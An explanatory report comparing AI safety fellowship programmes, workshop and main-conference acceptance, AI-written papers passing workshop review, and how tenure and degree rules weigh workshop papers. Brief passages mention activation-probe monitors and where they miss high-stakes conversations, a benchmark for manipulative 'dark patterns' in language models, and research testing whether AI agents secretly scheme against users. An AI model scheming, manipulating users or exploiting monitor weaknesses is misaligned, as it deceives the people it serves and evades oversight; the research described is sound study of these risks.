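### A main-conference paper from one spring

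The spring 2025 cohort offers a better test. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) asked whether a cheap classifier could flag conversations in which a bad answer from a language model might cause serious harm. Checking every conversation with another language model is expensive for companies. A probe is cheaper because it reuses activations that the chat model has already computed.

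The team had GPT-4o write about 8,000 training examples and removed those that were too easy to classify from words like "emergency". They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, and tested them on real-world data unlike the training examples, including medical transcripts and mental health discussions. McKenzie and colleagues report in a blog post that the best probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91, which means they ranked a high-stakes conversation above a low-stakes one about 91% of the time. Language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters did about as well, but needed roughly a million times as much computation.

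The probes were weaker when false alarms had to be rare. At a false-positive rate of 1%, they caught about 43% of high-stakes conversations, against about 55% for a prompted 70-billion-parameter model. They also wrongly flagged the sentence "I took my food delivery via the emergency exit" as high-stakes. The team therefore proposed using probes as a first filter and sending uncertain cases to a model that uses more compute. This combination worked better than either method alone.

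The project had enough separate parts for four people to work on, including the training data, several types of probe, the language-model baselines and a search for failures. One person could have finished the basic probe in ten weeks, but probably not all the comparisons that made the work convincing as a main-conference paper.

The cohort also finished its papers at about the right time for NeurIPS. It ended on 9 May 2025, and the main NeurIPS deadline fell in May in both 2024 and 2026. McKenzie and colleagues had a preprint dated 12 June. McKenzie presented the work on 19 July at the Actionable Interpretability Workshop, where ICML lists it as the first of four contributed talks. The programme doesn't mention awards, though that listing makes the paper an obvious candidate for the best-paper award. NeurIPS published the paper in its main-conference proceedings.

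Short projects can therefore reach main conferences, at least when a full-time team has a well-chosen question and strong supervision. The probes paper had four fellows and three co-authors with more experience. A fellow working alone shouldn't expect LASR's results, and even a LASR team would be wise to plan for a workshop and treat the main conference as a possibility.

### How the dates have shifted

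LASR's perfect record in 2024 owes something to the calendar. That cohort started on 1 July, so by 30 August, the date NeurIPS suggested to its workshops, teams had worked on their projects for eight weeks. SoLaR's deadline of 14 September gave them two more. The 2026 summer cohort started on 20 July and had less time:

| LASR cohort | Deadline | Position in the programme |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July–16 October 2026 | NeurIPS workshops, 29 August | End of the sixth week |
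| 20 July–16 October 2026 | ICLR workshops, 1 February 2027 | About 15 weeks after the end |
| 11 January–9 April 2027 | ICLR workshops, 1 February 2027 | Start of the fourth week |
| 11 January–9 April 2027 | ICML workshops, 24 April if 2027 follows 2026 | 15 days after the end |
| 11 January–9 April 2027 | NeurIPS main conference, 6 May on the same assumption | 27 days after the end |

The 2026 summer teams spent week 0 choosing a project, so they had done only five weeks of research by 29 August. They could have submitted a short paper on an early result. A workshop that accepted papers until mid-September would have given them about seven weeks, a much more reasonable time to run an experiment and its baselines.

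Teams that missed those workshops faced a fifteen-week wait. If ICML keeps its main conference deadline in late January, that deadline will fall within days of the ICLR workshop date. A summer team that carries on working could therefore prepare a full paper for ICML and a shorter version for an ICLR workshop, provided the workshop is non-archival. The team would need a way to fund this work, since the wait is longer than the programme itself.

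The winter 2027 cohort has the best dates. Its teams can draft a paper in their last two weeks, submit it to an ICML workshop two weeks later, and still have twelve days before the likely NeurIPS main deadline, so they don't need to choose between the two in January.

### Apart starts with a weekend

Apart Research starts with a 48-hour hackathon, which people can join online or at a local site, rather than asking them to leave a job for three months. Teams submit a short research report at the end. Apart then selects some of them for its Studio, where they spend four to six weeks turning the idea into a proposal, and selects again for a fellowship of four to six months. Before it added the Studio in late 2024, Apart described a single online fellowship of three to six months.

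A funding appeal by JaimeRV (2025), *How Apart Research would use marginal funding to scale AI safety talent*, gives totals for each stage up to November 2025:

| Stage | Length | Total reported |
|---|---|---|
| Hackathons | 48 hours | 45 events, over 5,000 participants, 485 reports |
| Studio | 4–6 weeks | 45 participants since December 2024 |
| Fellowship | 4–6 months | 105 fellows |
| Peer-reviewed publications | | 22 |

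Apart has had more fellows than Studio participants because the fellowship is older. The totals work out to one publication for every 22 hackathon reports, or one for about every five fellows. Neither ratio is a success rate. Fellows write in teams, so one paper may account for several of them, and some fellows were presumably still working when Apart counted. A later profile by Apart Research gives higher totals of 55 events and over 6,000 participants but still gives 22 papers, so either no new papers had come out or nobody had updated that figure.

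Most people who enter a hackathon won't publish anything, and Apart doesn't expect them to. JaimeRV describes "a wide entry and a narrow exit" and calls dropping people after a hackathon or the Studio a feature. Many entrants are beginners. *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety* describes a local site where 33 people came on the first day and 25 submitted a report, most of whom had never done AI safety research. A hackathon lets them find out whether they like it by committing only a weekend.

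### Workshop papers, conference papers and DarkBench

Apart doesn't say how many of its 22 publications were at workshops and how many were at main conferences. The distinction matters because Apart seems to have counted workshop papers as conference papers before. In its earlier appeal, it credits its fellows in 2023 with "3 conference papers" in one passage and describes three papers "at ACL and workshop tracks of NeurIPS and ICLR" in another. These appear to be the same three, in which case probably only the paper at ACL, a large conference on natural language processing, could have been in a main programme. Ten of the 24 fellows had finished their research by then, and five more papers were under review.

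Hackathon projects can reach workshops. One hackathon on failures in multi-agent AI systems produced 21 projects, two of which became NeurIPS workshop papers. More recently, according to JaimeRV, many Studio proposals went straight to NeurIPS workshops, so some teams apparently needed only a weekend and another four to six weeks.

For June to November 2025, the appeal does separate the two kinds of paper:

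| NeurIPS 2025 | Main conference | Workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Apart teams | 1 | 4 |
| Apart alumni | At least 2 | At least 2 |

The workshop papers included a spotlight at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop. Apart also reports that a hackathon follow-up was accepted, but doesn't say at what kind of venue. It says it missed a second main-conference paper because of "capacity issues", which it doesn't explain. The alumni papers are a sign that people kept doing research, but Apart deserves less credit for them than for work done in its own programme. Excluding the alumni papers, workshops accepted four times as many Apart papers as the main conference did.

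Apart's best-known result is DarkBench, a benchmark for "dark patterns" in language models. In interface design, where the term comes from, dark patterns are tricks that steer users into choices they might not otherwise make. ICLR accepted the DarkBench paper for an oral presentation at its 2025 main conference. JaimeRV puts it in the top 1.8% of accepted papers, but 1.8% is probably the share of all submissions that received an oral. The benchmark also led the EU AI Office to invite Esben Kran, then Apart's chief executive, to give technical help with tests for manipulation.

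DarkBench shows that a small organisation outside the universities and large companies can produce work that a main conference ranks very highly. The appeal doesn't describe when or how the project began, so DarkBench isn't evidence that a weekend project can become an oral in six months. It is also the best of 22 publications, so an applicant should expect something closer to the four workshop papers.

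### Choosing people before or after a result

LASR chooses participants before they start the project, using an application form, a skills test and an interview, while Apart chooses them after seeing a report. Apart's method suits people with an unusual background or a job they can't leave, since they can prove themselves in a weekend. Apart also drops weak ideas early, after two days of work rather than three months.

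The best report of many may stand out partly because of luck. If forty teams each run a small experiment, a few will get a striking result by chance, and judges are likely to notice those. A team that enters the Studio should therefore repeat its main experiment with new data before building on it. This is less of a problem for LASR teams because their supervisors picked the question before anyone had a result, but they are more likely to discover in week six that the answer is uninteresting.

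The acceptance figures also depend on which projects are counted. LASR's 2023 and 2024 figures include every group it admitted, so weak projects lower the rate. Apart's 22 papers could give a high or low rate, depending on whether Apart divided them by the number of hackathon reports, Studio projects or completed fellowships. Neither programme publishes the share of fellowship teams whose paper was accepted within a year, split by type of venue, which would be the most useful figure for someone deciding where to apply.

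Working in a team also makes individual credit less clear. McKenzie, Pawar, Blandfort and Bankes share one main-conference paper, and the preprint marks all four names with the same asterisk, apparently for equal contributions. Someone who reads only "McKenzie and colleagues" won't know that. A fellow on a solo project gets clearer credit, but has nobody to take over the baselines if they fall ill.

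The costs also differ. LASR will pay each participant £15,000 for living expenses in winter 2027. That comes to £45,000 to £60,000 for each team's paper, before office space and staff. Apart estimates that supporting one person costs about $1,000 in the Studio and $5,000 in the fellowship. Living expenses probably account for most of the difference, because Apart's fellows largely have to find that money elsewhere. Apart's earlier appeal asked for only $1,000 per fellow in stipends. A part-time fellow with a job may need six months to do what a LASR participant does in three.

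### When the money stops before the reviews arrive

Both programmes can end before reviewers have read the paper. LASR's 2024 cohort finished on 20 September, and SoLaR sent its decisions on 9 October. This is a bigger problem at a main conference, where authors also have to answer reviewers and may need to run new experiments. The last funded week for LASR's spring 2025 cohort was in May, seven months before NeurIPS met.

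MATS covers much of this period with its paid extension. LASR doesn't offer an equivalent in its calls for applicants, although it reports that many alumni have continued working with their supervisors. The absorption team evidently kept working for another year. Apart's longer fellowship can cover a workshop's review period comfortably and most of ICLR's four-month review. In November 2025, Apart had two papers under discussion with ICLR's reviewers. One of its teams had also won £60,000 from the UK AI Security Institute, which could fund much more than a round of revisions.

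Some projects continue without a conference paper. Elstner published an interim report from LASR's summer 2025 cohort on a forum, described the project as ongoing and referred readers to a fuller version on LASR's website. Elstner has also written up work from MATS on testing whether AI agents scheme, meaning they secretly pursue goals their users don't share. Researchers can keep doing research by joining another fellowship, but the next mentor may want them to work on a different project.

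A non-archival workshop is less work for a team that has broken up, because the team rarely has to reply to reviewers and can submit a rejected paper to another workshop with modest changes. Someone still has to make the corrections and present the poster, often months later and perhaps while working a new job. Teams should agree before the last week who will do that, who will keep the code and data, and who will answer the reviewers if the paper goes to a main conference.

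## What acceptance shows: a paid student programme and AI-written papers

Algoverse runs a twelve-week online research course aimed at high-school and college students. It charges each student $3,325 and expects them to submit work to AI conferences during the course, according to Landymore in *AI "Research" Papers Are Complete Slop, Experts Say*, an account of a Guardian report from December 2025. LASR pays its participants to do roughly the same work.

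On 27 October 2025, Algoverse (2025) announced that NeurIPS had accepted 60 papers by 230 of its students, up from seven papers the year before. By comparison, Apart had 22 peer-reviewed publications in total at about that time.

### How many of the 60 were workshop papers

Algoverse's papers all appear to be workshop papers. Algoverse lists them under 24 headings, such as "Mechanistic Interpretability", "LockLLM", "Reliable ML" and "Urban AI Systems", which read as workshop names, and there is no heading for the main conference. The list has 63 entries, but nine papers appear twice, which leaves 54 different titles. Algoverse called the list "ongoing", so it may not have added the other six yet.

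The nine repeats seem to be papers that two workshops accepted. One paper on misaligned behaviour in language models was a spotlight under "Mechanistic Interpretability" and an oral under "Universal Representations". ML4PhysicalSciences rejects any paper it finds at a second NeurIPS workshop, but other organisers evidently either don't check for duplicates or allow them.

Many of the papers cover safety topics such as jailbreaks, deception and sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter its user). Eight are listed under "Mechanistic Interpretability", including two spotlights, so some reviewers liked the work.

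### The dispute over the founder's 113 papers

Kevin Zhu, who founded Algoverse and recently finished a bachelor's degree at Berkeley, claimed 113 papers in 2025, 89 of them for presentation at NeurIPS. Many of Algoverse's students are co-authors. Neither Landymore nor General (2026), in *AI research boom draws scrutiny after single author claims 113 papers*, divides the 89 into workshop and main-conference papers. The 89 probably overlap heavily with the students' list, in which case most were workshop papers.

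Hany Farid, a professor of computer science at Berkeley, started the public argument with a LinkedIn post saying that it was impossible to read 100 technical papers a year carefully, let alone help to write them. Farid later told the Guardian that the papers were a "disaster", that Zhu could not have contributed meaningfully to them, and that the whole output was probably "vibe coding", meaning software produced by AI tools with little human checking. General reports that other researchers also complained about the range of subjects, which run from skin lesions to Indonesian dialects and nomadic herders in Africa. Each subject would normally need specialist knowledge, carefully chosen data and repeated experiments.

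Zhu neither confirmed nor denied that AI had written the papers. Zhu told the Guardian that the teams used standard productivity tools such as reference managers and spellcheckers, and sometimes language models to copy-edit or make the text clearer. On LinkedIn, Zhu says that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Stanford, MIT and Oxford have cited the work. Academics quoted by General respond that early citations can come before anyone has tested a finding. Algoverse says that deeper mentoring, tighter processes and higher standards explain the rise from seven papers to 60.

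The number of papers is a weak argument against the students. There were about four students per paper, the size of a large LASR team, and a team like that can produce a small result in twelve weeks. The objection to the founder's share is stronger, because 113 papers a year is about one every three days. The programme chairs of ICLR 2027 write that they find it hard to imagine one author contributing meaningfully to even 20 papers at a single conference. Farid's charge of vibe coding is weaker, because it is an impression and neither Landymore nor General describes anyone testing a particular paper.

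### How "accepted at NeurIPS" misleads

In its announcement, Algoverse describes NeurIPS to readers "new to the space" as the most prestigious conference in the field, with groundbreaking publications. That description fits the main conference. The word "workshop" appears only once, in the heading "Language Agents Workshop", and a parent could not learn from the announcement that each workshop recruits its own reviewers or that NeurIPS does not publish workshop papers in its proceedings.

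People in the field use the same shorthand, so the wording isn't necessarily meant to deceive. LASR and Apart also blur the distinction between workshop and main-conference papers in some of their figures. Zhu's LinkedIn claim of "100+ top conference papers" is harder to defend if most of them were workshop papers.

The criticism can mislead in the same way. Landymore blames people like Zhu for the rise in NeurIPS submissions to over 21,500, but that figure is for the main research track, which received 21,575 valid submissions according to Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*. Workshop papers go through separate calls and don't count towards it. Someone who read only the headlines could easily conclude that the main conference had accepted 89 papers from one person.

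### Three AI-written papers at an ICLR workshop

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, ran a more direct test of what workshop reviewers accept. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI Scientist, a system that uses existing language models to do a whole research project. It proposes ideas, searches the literature and discards ideas that are too close to earlier work. It then writes and runs code for many versions of an experiment, plots the results and writes the paper.

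The team gave the system the theme of I Can't Believe It's Not Better, the ICLR 2025 workshop on negative results. People discarded weaker outputs at each stage and picked three finished papers based on whether the idea suited the workshop, the code worked and the formatting was correct. They did not edit the papers. ICLR's leadership and the workshop's organisers agreed to the experiment beforehand, and an ethics board at the University of British Columbia approved it. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review came from an AI system, but not which ones.

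One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, which put it in the top 45% of submissions. It reported a failed attempt to make neural networks better at combining familiar parts in new ways. The other two papers did not meet the bar for acceptance.

The team then withdrew the successful paper, as it had promised to do regardless of the outcome, so the organisers never made a final decision on it. They told the team that they would in all likelihood have accepted it. Sakana AI still calls the paper a publication in the headline of *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025). A footnote defines passing peer review as scoring above the workshop's average acceptance threshold.

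The team also reviewed the three papers itself, using the main conference's standards. It judged one good enough for a workshop and none for the main conference. One paper credited the LSTM, a well-known type of neural network from 1997, to an author writing in 2016.

### What one success in three can show

If each of three papers had a 70% chance of acceptance, the workshop's overall rate, at most one would be accepted about 22% of the time. One acceptance in three therefore doesn't prove that the AI papers were worse than the average human submission, or that they were as good. A 95% confidence interval for their underlying acceptance rate runs from about 1% to 91%.

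That interval applies only to papers that people had selected. Lu and colleagues would have needed to submit a random sample of the system's output to estimate how often it produces an acceptable paper, and the workshop was very unlikely to have enough reviewers for that. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist quoted in Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*, thinks a mediocre graduate student would also get one paper in three into a venue that accepts 70%.

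Three reviewers who had been warned about AI papers still gave one of them better scores than most of the human work. That one case is enough to show that a workshop acceptance doesn't establish that a person did the research or understands it. Generating a paper with AI also takes little money or time. Jeff Clune, one of the senior researchers on the project, estimated that a paper took about $140 and 15 hours, while Schneider thought a graduate student might need a semester for a first workshop paper.

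The experiment used models from early 2025 or before, so it is a poor guide to what AI can do now. Lu and colleagues built an automated reviewer and found that it gave higher scores to papers produced with newer models. Other attempts have had mixed results:

- The Autoscience Institute reported getting AI-generated papers into ICLR workshops before Sakana did. Sakana AI describes what are probably the same papers as partly human-written, and writes that a track for tiny papers accepted them although their reviewers, on average, recommended rejection. Sakana is a competitor, so its account may not be neutral.
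- Intology claimed that its system, Zochi, got a paper into the main proceedings of ACL. People checked the results and dealt with the reviewers.
- *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) describes a conference for papers with an AI as first author. Language models reviewed 253 complete submissions, human experts also read the best 79, and the committee accepted 48, or 19%.
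- *MLReplicate* (2026) sent 37 papers from six research systems to automated reviewers. The version of the AI Scientist that had succeeded at ICLR got no acceptances, which the study attributes mainly to poor writing. Another system, Agent Laboratory, got five.

The last two used automated reviewers for all or most of the assessment, so their rates can't be compared directly with those of an ordinary workshop.

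### Acceptance rates at workshops and main conferences

Sakana AI put typical acceptance rates at 60–70% for workshops like the one it chose and 20–30% for the main conferences. The few published figures fit these estimates fairly well, but safety workshops often don't report both the number of papers submitted and the number accepted, so their rates can't be calculated.

| Venue | Submissions | Accepted | Rate |
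|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, ICML 2024 | 143 | 93 | 65% |
| I Can't Believe It's Not Better, ICLR 2025 | 43 reviewed | Not stated | 70% |
| SoLaR, NeurIPS 2023 | Not stated | 60 | Unknown |
| Agents in the Wild, ICLR 2026 | 235 | Not stated | Unknown |
| ICLR 2025 main conference | 11,672 | 3,703 | 32% |
| NeurIPS 2025 main conference | 21,575 | Not stated | 25% |
| ICLR 2026 main conference | 19,525 | 5,355 | 27% |

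The 27.4% acceptance rate that ICLR (2026) reports counts 5,042 withdrawals and 779 rejections without full consideration as failures. This rate is probably fairer to compare with workshop rates than the 39% acceptance rate among papers that reached a decision, which would narrow the gap considerably. Most of the withdrawn papers would presumably have been rejected, since their average score in Paper Copilot's count was 3.36, compared with 3.96 for rejected papers.

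A typical workshop seems to accept papers at two to three times the rate of a main conference. A given paper's chances don't necessarily double or triple, because different people submit to each. Workshops attract more beginners and unfinished projects, but they also take work by experienced researchers whose full papers are under review elsewhere. A low acceptance rate doesn't prove quality, as the 19% at Agents4Science shows. One reliable rate from a single safety workshop is also weak evidence, and the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop has since received more than five times as many submissions.

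### More papers and new limits

Main-conference submissions have grown quickly too. NeurIPS received 12,343 in 2023, 15,671 in 2024 and 21,575 in 2025, according to Goldman. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that ICML 2026 involved over 24,000 papers. ICLR submissions grew by two thirds between 2025 and 2026.

ICLR 2027 reportedly received about 60,000 submissions, roughly three times as many as the year before. The figure comes from a social media post by Hiemstra (2026), who attached a screenshot of another researcher's claim that the 2027 conference had drawn more submissions than all previous ones combined. The table in the screenshot ends with 55,972 for 2026, which must be a running total, since ICLR's official figure for that year is 19,525. ICLR's post about its 2027 submission policies gives no total, so 60,000 is best treated as a rough figure.

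That post explains why ICLR introduced limits. About 20% of its 2026 submissions had no author who was serving as a reviewer. ICLR rejected a quarter of these without full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of other papers, although it called many of them excellent. For 2027 it therefore capped each author at 20 submissions, in addition to limiting teams of newcomers to one paper. Fewer than 0.2% of authors had exceeded 20 the year before. ICLR concedes that the newcomer rule could lead experienced researchers to offer "gift authorships" on work they had no part in.

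The rules for workshops are looser. A workshop at ICLR 2026 may accept AI systems as main authors if its proposal explains which systems it will allow, what they will do and how people will check their work. However, ICLR bans AI-generated papers in the tiny and short tracks. Araujo and colleagues justify the ban by calling these tracks a "participatory initiative", meant to bring people in.

The ban is hard to enforce, so it will mainly deter people who are willing to be honest about how they wrote a paper. Yanan Sui, one of the chairs who wrote those rules, told Scientific American that conferences usually lack tools to detect AI-generated work reliably. Aaron Schein, an organiser of the workshop in Sakana's experiment, doubted that anything could be done to stop such papers.

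For 2026, NeurIPS limited each workshop's organising group to eight people and each person to two workshop proposals. It introduced both rules to protect the quality of workshops, and found only five violations. Neither rule restricts authors, and the guidance by Zamzmi and colleagues doesn't cap how many workshop papers one person may submit, so another author could submit 89.

### What reviewers can catch

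A workshop reviewer with two or three weeks to review a four-page paper can tell whether the question makes sense, whether the paper suits the workshop and whether an obvious baseline is missing. The reviewers in Sakana's experiment rejected two of the three papers. But workshop reviewers are much less likely to run the code or notice that a plausible number is wrong, and they can't ask where the number came from if authors have no chance to reply.

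Some problems are visible to anyone who reads closely. In *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs*, Shah (2026) searched ICLR 2027 submissions and found 20 with unfinished or doubtful entries, many openly labelled. One has a table caption that describes every value as a simulated placeholder. Others have "TBD" in place of results, in one case in the abstract. Shah cautions that such statements don't prove that the authors used AI or meant to mislead anyone. These were submissions to a main conference, and ICLR may well reject them all. A more careful fabricator would delete the captions, leaving nothing for a search or a quick review to find.

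Main-conference reviewers miss problems too. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, checked more than 4,000 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and reported invented citations in at least 53. Each paper had passed three or more reviewers, which shows how little attention reviewers pay to reference lists. In a reply quoted by Goldman, the NeurIPS board pointed out that a bad reference doesn't necessarily invalidate a paper's content, since an author might have asked a language model only to format the bibliography.

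Conferences can catch invented references if they look for them. For its 2026 conference, ICLR ran an automated check on references, had at least three people look at each flagged paper, and rejected those confirmed to contain invented references. The human checks were essential because the software raised many false alarms. A workshop could use the same software, but would struggle to find enough people to do the human checks in two weeks.

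Reviewers also disagree about quality. Lu and colleagues cite an experiment at NeurIPS 2021 in which two groups of reviewers judged the same papers, and report that one group rejected 52% of the papers the other accepted. Acceptance at a main conference is therefore a noisy signal too, though it follows more scrutiny and a chance for authors to answer criticism.

A conference also can't be sure that its reviewers read the papers themselves. At ICML 2026, Dudík compared reviewers who were barred from using language models with others who could use them in limited ways. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted using one. The policy had almost no effect on which papers were accepted, but because so many reviewers broke the rules, the experiment can't show what an enforced ban would do.

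### The case for light review

Workshop organisers could reasonably reply that they never meant to certify anything. The conferences ask them to host informal discussion that builds communities and clarifies a field's open questions. For that purpose, a reviewer only has to decide whether a paper is worth discussing. Wrongly accepting a paper gives the workshop one weak poster, while rejecting a good but unfinished project may deprive a newcomer of the feedback they needed to finish it.

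Stricter review would also make workshops much less useful to fellows. Reviewers who require complete evidence might reject a three-month project with one model and a puzzling result, even though another presenter at the workshop might be able to explain that result. Visitors to a poster can also question the author directly, which is a good way to find out whether the author understands the paper.

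This is a good defence of the event, but it doesn't help people who weren't there. In explaining the 2027 limits, ICLR says that outside the research community, peer review gives non-experts a reason to trust a finding and helps institutions allocate jobs and money. Workshop review was not designed for either use. Authors can at least avoid adding to the confusion by giving the workshop's full name, including the word "workshop", wherever they list the paper.

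## Who counts a workshop paper, and for what

Authors list workshop acceptances on their CVs, even though the organisers may not mean to certify anything. Most formal academic rules give a non-archival workshop paper little or no weight. Doctoral admissions and safety fellowships rely more on individual judgement, and there the research experience behind the paper usually matters more than the acceptance.

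### Tenure and promotion committees

In North America, an assistant professor usually has about six years to earn tenure, a permanent post. Computer science departments can take advice on tenure decisions from the Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents nearly 300 university departments, laboratories and companies. The CRA's *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025), a short document for senior university leaders, calls rigorously reviewed conferences the field's primary place to publish. Its example of a competitive acceptance rate is below 20%, lower than the 27% at ICLR's main conference in 2026. It doesn't mention workshops, but it lists "early dissemination" among other valuable ways to share research.

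Amato, Daescu and colleagues (2025) write in *Hiring and Promotion Guidance for Computing Researchers* that a proper assessment should "go beyond counting archival publications". They call a venue's quality a useful but imperfect guide, because strong papers sometimes appear in weaker venues. A professor with an excellent workshop paper could quote that passage. But they also recommend sending outside reviewers only a small number of representative publications. According to Informatics Europe's *CRA Recommendations for Hiring, Promotion and Tenure*, an earlier CRA memo advised hiring committees to concentrate on a candidate's top one or two publications. Few people would include a four-page workshop paper in such a short selection, so a committee that stops counting papers may ignore workshops altogether.

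The CRA can only advise, but departments do use its work. According to Swarthmore College's *CS Department Tenure Guidelines*, the department gives the college's tenure committee the shorter CRA document to help it evaluate candidates. Departments also have their own criteria, which vary a lot.

The University of Colorado Colorado Springs has unusually exact publication requirements. Its *Criteria, Standards and Evidence for Reappointment, Promotion and Tenure* (2020) requires ten refereed publications for a "meritorious" rating in research and 15 for an "excellent" one, as well as grants and good outside letters. A refereed publication must have received several formal written reviews before acceptance and publication. A non-archival workshop paper with three reviews meets the review requirement, but a committee could reasonably decide that it hasn't been published.

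Two of the ten papers, or three of the 15, must also be "significant". A workshop paper can qualify in either of two ways:

- It is refereed, and the venue is on one of Google Scholar's top-20 lists or has an h-index of at least 20, which means that at least 20 of its papers have 20 or more citations each.
- The paper itself has at least 30 citations in work by other people.

The venue doesn't matter in the second route, so a workshop paper that many researchers build on could count for more than an obscure conference paper, although most workshop papers won't get that many citations.

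The University of Oregon's *Review, Promotion and Tenure Procedures and Guidelines* (2017) requires candidates to have a strong record in leading journals and "conference/workshop proceedings", and treats acceptance rates as a sign of significance. This wording suits archival workshops much better, since a NeurIPS workshop has no proceedings and a typical workshop's acceptance rate would not help a candidate's case. Because "workshop" covers both kinds, Whitman College, in its *Computer Science Scholarship Guidelines* (2016), asks anyone with a workshop paper to explain the nature of the venue.

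Whitman values non-archival conference activities, such as posters, but considers them "neither necessary nor sufficient" for tenure. Under Lafayette College's *Scholarship Requirements* (2023), candidates normally need about one peer-reviewed journal or conference paper a year. Lafayette accepts workshop publications as additional evidence of promise, along with software, invited talks and unfinished work. Saint Louis University (2017) treats refereed papers in selective proceedings, journals or edited books as the most important evidence of research quality.

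The University of Washington's computer science school does not require a set number of papers. It expects the strongest senior researchers in a candidate's field to speak confidently about the impact of the candidate's work (Allen School, 2026). A workshop paper could help if it impressed one of those researchers, but merely listing it on a CV would help very little.

These documents are better evidence of what a committee may count than of how its members vote. Three of them are about ten years old. Even Colorado Springs calls its thresholds sufficient but not necessary, so its committee can let a candidate's strength in one area offset a small shortfall in another.

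Faculty hiring committees probably give workshop papers even less weight. Amato and colleagues report that 33% of new assistant professors in 2024 had completed a postdoc, up from 15% in 2018. Candidates who have done a postdoc have had extra years to turn early results into full papers, and a committee may wonder why a three-year-old workshop paper never became one.

### How rankings treat workshops

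CSRankings, a website that ranks computer science departments by their publications, excludes workshop papers in practice. Its *FAQ* doesn't mention workshops by name, but the site counts only papers of at least six pages at the very top conferences in each area. A four-page workshop paper is too short, and even a nine-page one doesn't count because workshops aren't among the listed conferences. CSRankings keeps the list short to avoid giving professors an incentive to aim for less selective venues.

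The site also divides credit equally among all authors. A professor who writes a paper with three students gets a quarter of a point, and the students' shares are not counted. CSRankings combines areas by adding one to the department's total in each area and taking the geometric mean of the results. A department with 8 points in one area and 3 in another scores √(9 × 4) = 6. The professor's paper would raise the score to √(9 × 4.25), or about 6.18, if it appeared at a listed conference in the second area, but would leave it at 6 if it appeared only at a workshop.

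In ICORE, an international ranking of computing conferences, a conference's rank applies only to full papers in its main track, not to "short papers or satellite events." A paper at an ICML workshop therefore doesn't carry ICML's rank.

Departments pay attention to both rankings, though neither determines who gets tenure. Washington State University's *CS Publication Venues*, a list of venues the department considers acceptable, puts an asterisk next to each conference that appears in CSRankings.

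### Why a professor may gain little

An assistant professor who supervises a safety fellow for twelve weeks on a project that ends as a workshop paper gets no credit in CSRankings and, at most universities, a minor entry in the tenure file. At Colorado Springs, five of the 15 papers needed for an "excellent" rating must have the candidate or one of the candidate's students as first author. A fellow from an outside programme probably doesn't qualify as the professor's student, so a paper with the fellow as first author wouldn't count toward those five even after full publication.

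Supervision also takes time from other work. When MATS surveyed its Winter 2023–24 mentors, 95% indicated that taking on another fellow would have slowed their own projects. Far more had expected the programme to advance their research agenda than reported that it did. Not all of these mentors were professors, but a professor with a tenure deadline has even more reason to worry about lost time.

The work counts for more if the team turns the workshop paper into a main-conference paper. At Colorado Springs, a paper at ICML or NeurIPS would clearly count as refereed and should count as significant. Once a candidate has two significant papers, each additional one counts as two of the ten papers required for a meritorious rating. The professor could also send the conference paper to outside reviewers as a representative publication.

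Most of the formal credit therefore comes from the last stage of the project, which usually happens after the fellowship has ended. A professor may reasonably prefer a question that can grow into a longer paper, or lose interest once it is clear that the question can't. A fellow should ask in the first week whether the supervisor expects a full paper and who will finish it.

A workshop paper can still help a professor's case on grounds other than research. Amato and colleagues want committees to treat student co-authors as evidence of mentoring. Lafayette particularly values research that meaningfully involves its students, and Whitman especially values non-archival work when undergraduates are the main authors or presenters. At a small teaching college, a student-led workshop paper could be well worth a summer's work.

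Organising a workshop may earn more formal recognition than publishing at one. The Allen School expects assistant professors to serve the research community, and it lists workshop organiser as one of the roles that can meet this expectation.

### Doctoral degrees

Some universities require doctoral students to publish before they graduate, and their rules tend to exclude workshops. Under Lanzhou University's *Graduation Requirements*, one route to a doctorate is one paper at a venue in Class A of the China Computer Federation's ranking. Another is three papers in Class B venues or general indexed journals, and any Class B conference papers "must be presented at the main conference". Three NeurIPS workshop papers would not count towards either route.

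Master's students at Lanzhou can instead use one paper from an "Australian Class A conference". That probably refers to the ranking now called ICORE, which began in Australia. A conference's ICORE rank does not extend to its satellite events.

Idaho State University requires either two journal papers, one journal paper plus two full conference papers, or four full conference papers. A four-page workshop paper almost certainly doesn't count as a full conference paper.

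Other universities leave the decision to the thesis examiners. The summary in NYU's *Ph.D. Degree Requirements*, for students who started in autumn 2025 or earlier, lists courses, teaching, a thesis proposal and a thesis defence, but no required number of publications. A workshop paper can become part of a thesis chapter there, but the student still has to convince the committee that the research is good enough. A main-conference acceptance would reassure the committee more than a workshop acceptance.

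Degree rules are stronger evidence than tenure criteria because a student who misses a fixed requirement can't graduate without an exception. But three universities are too few to show what is normal, so students should check their own programme's rules before spending a summer on a workshop paper.

### Applicants to doctoral programmes

Publications help people get into doctoral programmes, but the standard depends on the applicant. In *Advice to Prospective Students*, a machine learning professor at the University of California San Diego writes that applicants with a master's degree almost need one or two papers "in the same venues as my lab". From undergraduates, the professor expects relevant project experience, "if not published work". A workshop paper would fit that expectation well. For a master's student, however, a NeurIPS workshop may not count as the same venue as NeurIPS.

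Charles Sutton, a machine learning researcher, was less demanding. In *How do you break into a career in machine learning?* (2020), he told an applicant that publications helped but weren't necessary, and that applicants to higher-ranked programmes needed all the help they could get. Each source gives one person's opinion, and neither singles out workshop papers. Sutton's advice is also several years old, and competition may have raised expectations since.

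To an admissions reader, a workshop acceptance shows that a few reviewers liked the paper. The applicant's account of the project shows whether they understand the question, the method and what went wrong. The supervisor can say in a letter who had the idea, who found a particular bug and whether the applicant would cope with five years of research. Reviewers can't know these things, especially when they review anonymously and the paper has four authors.

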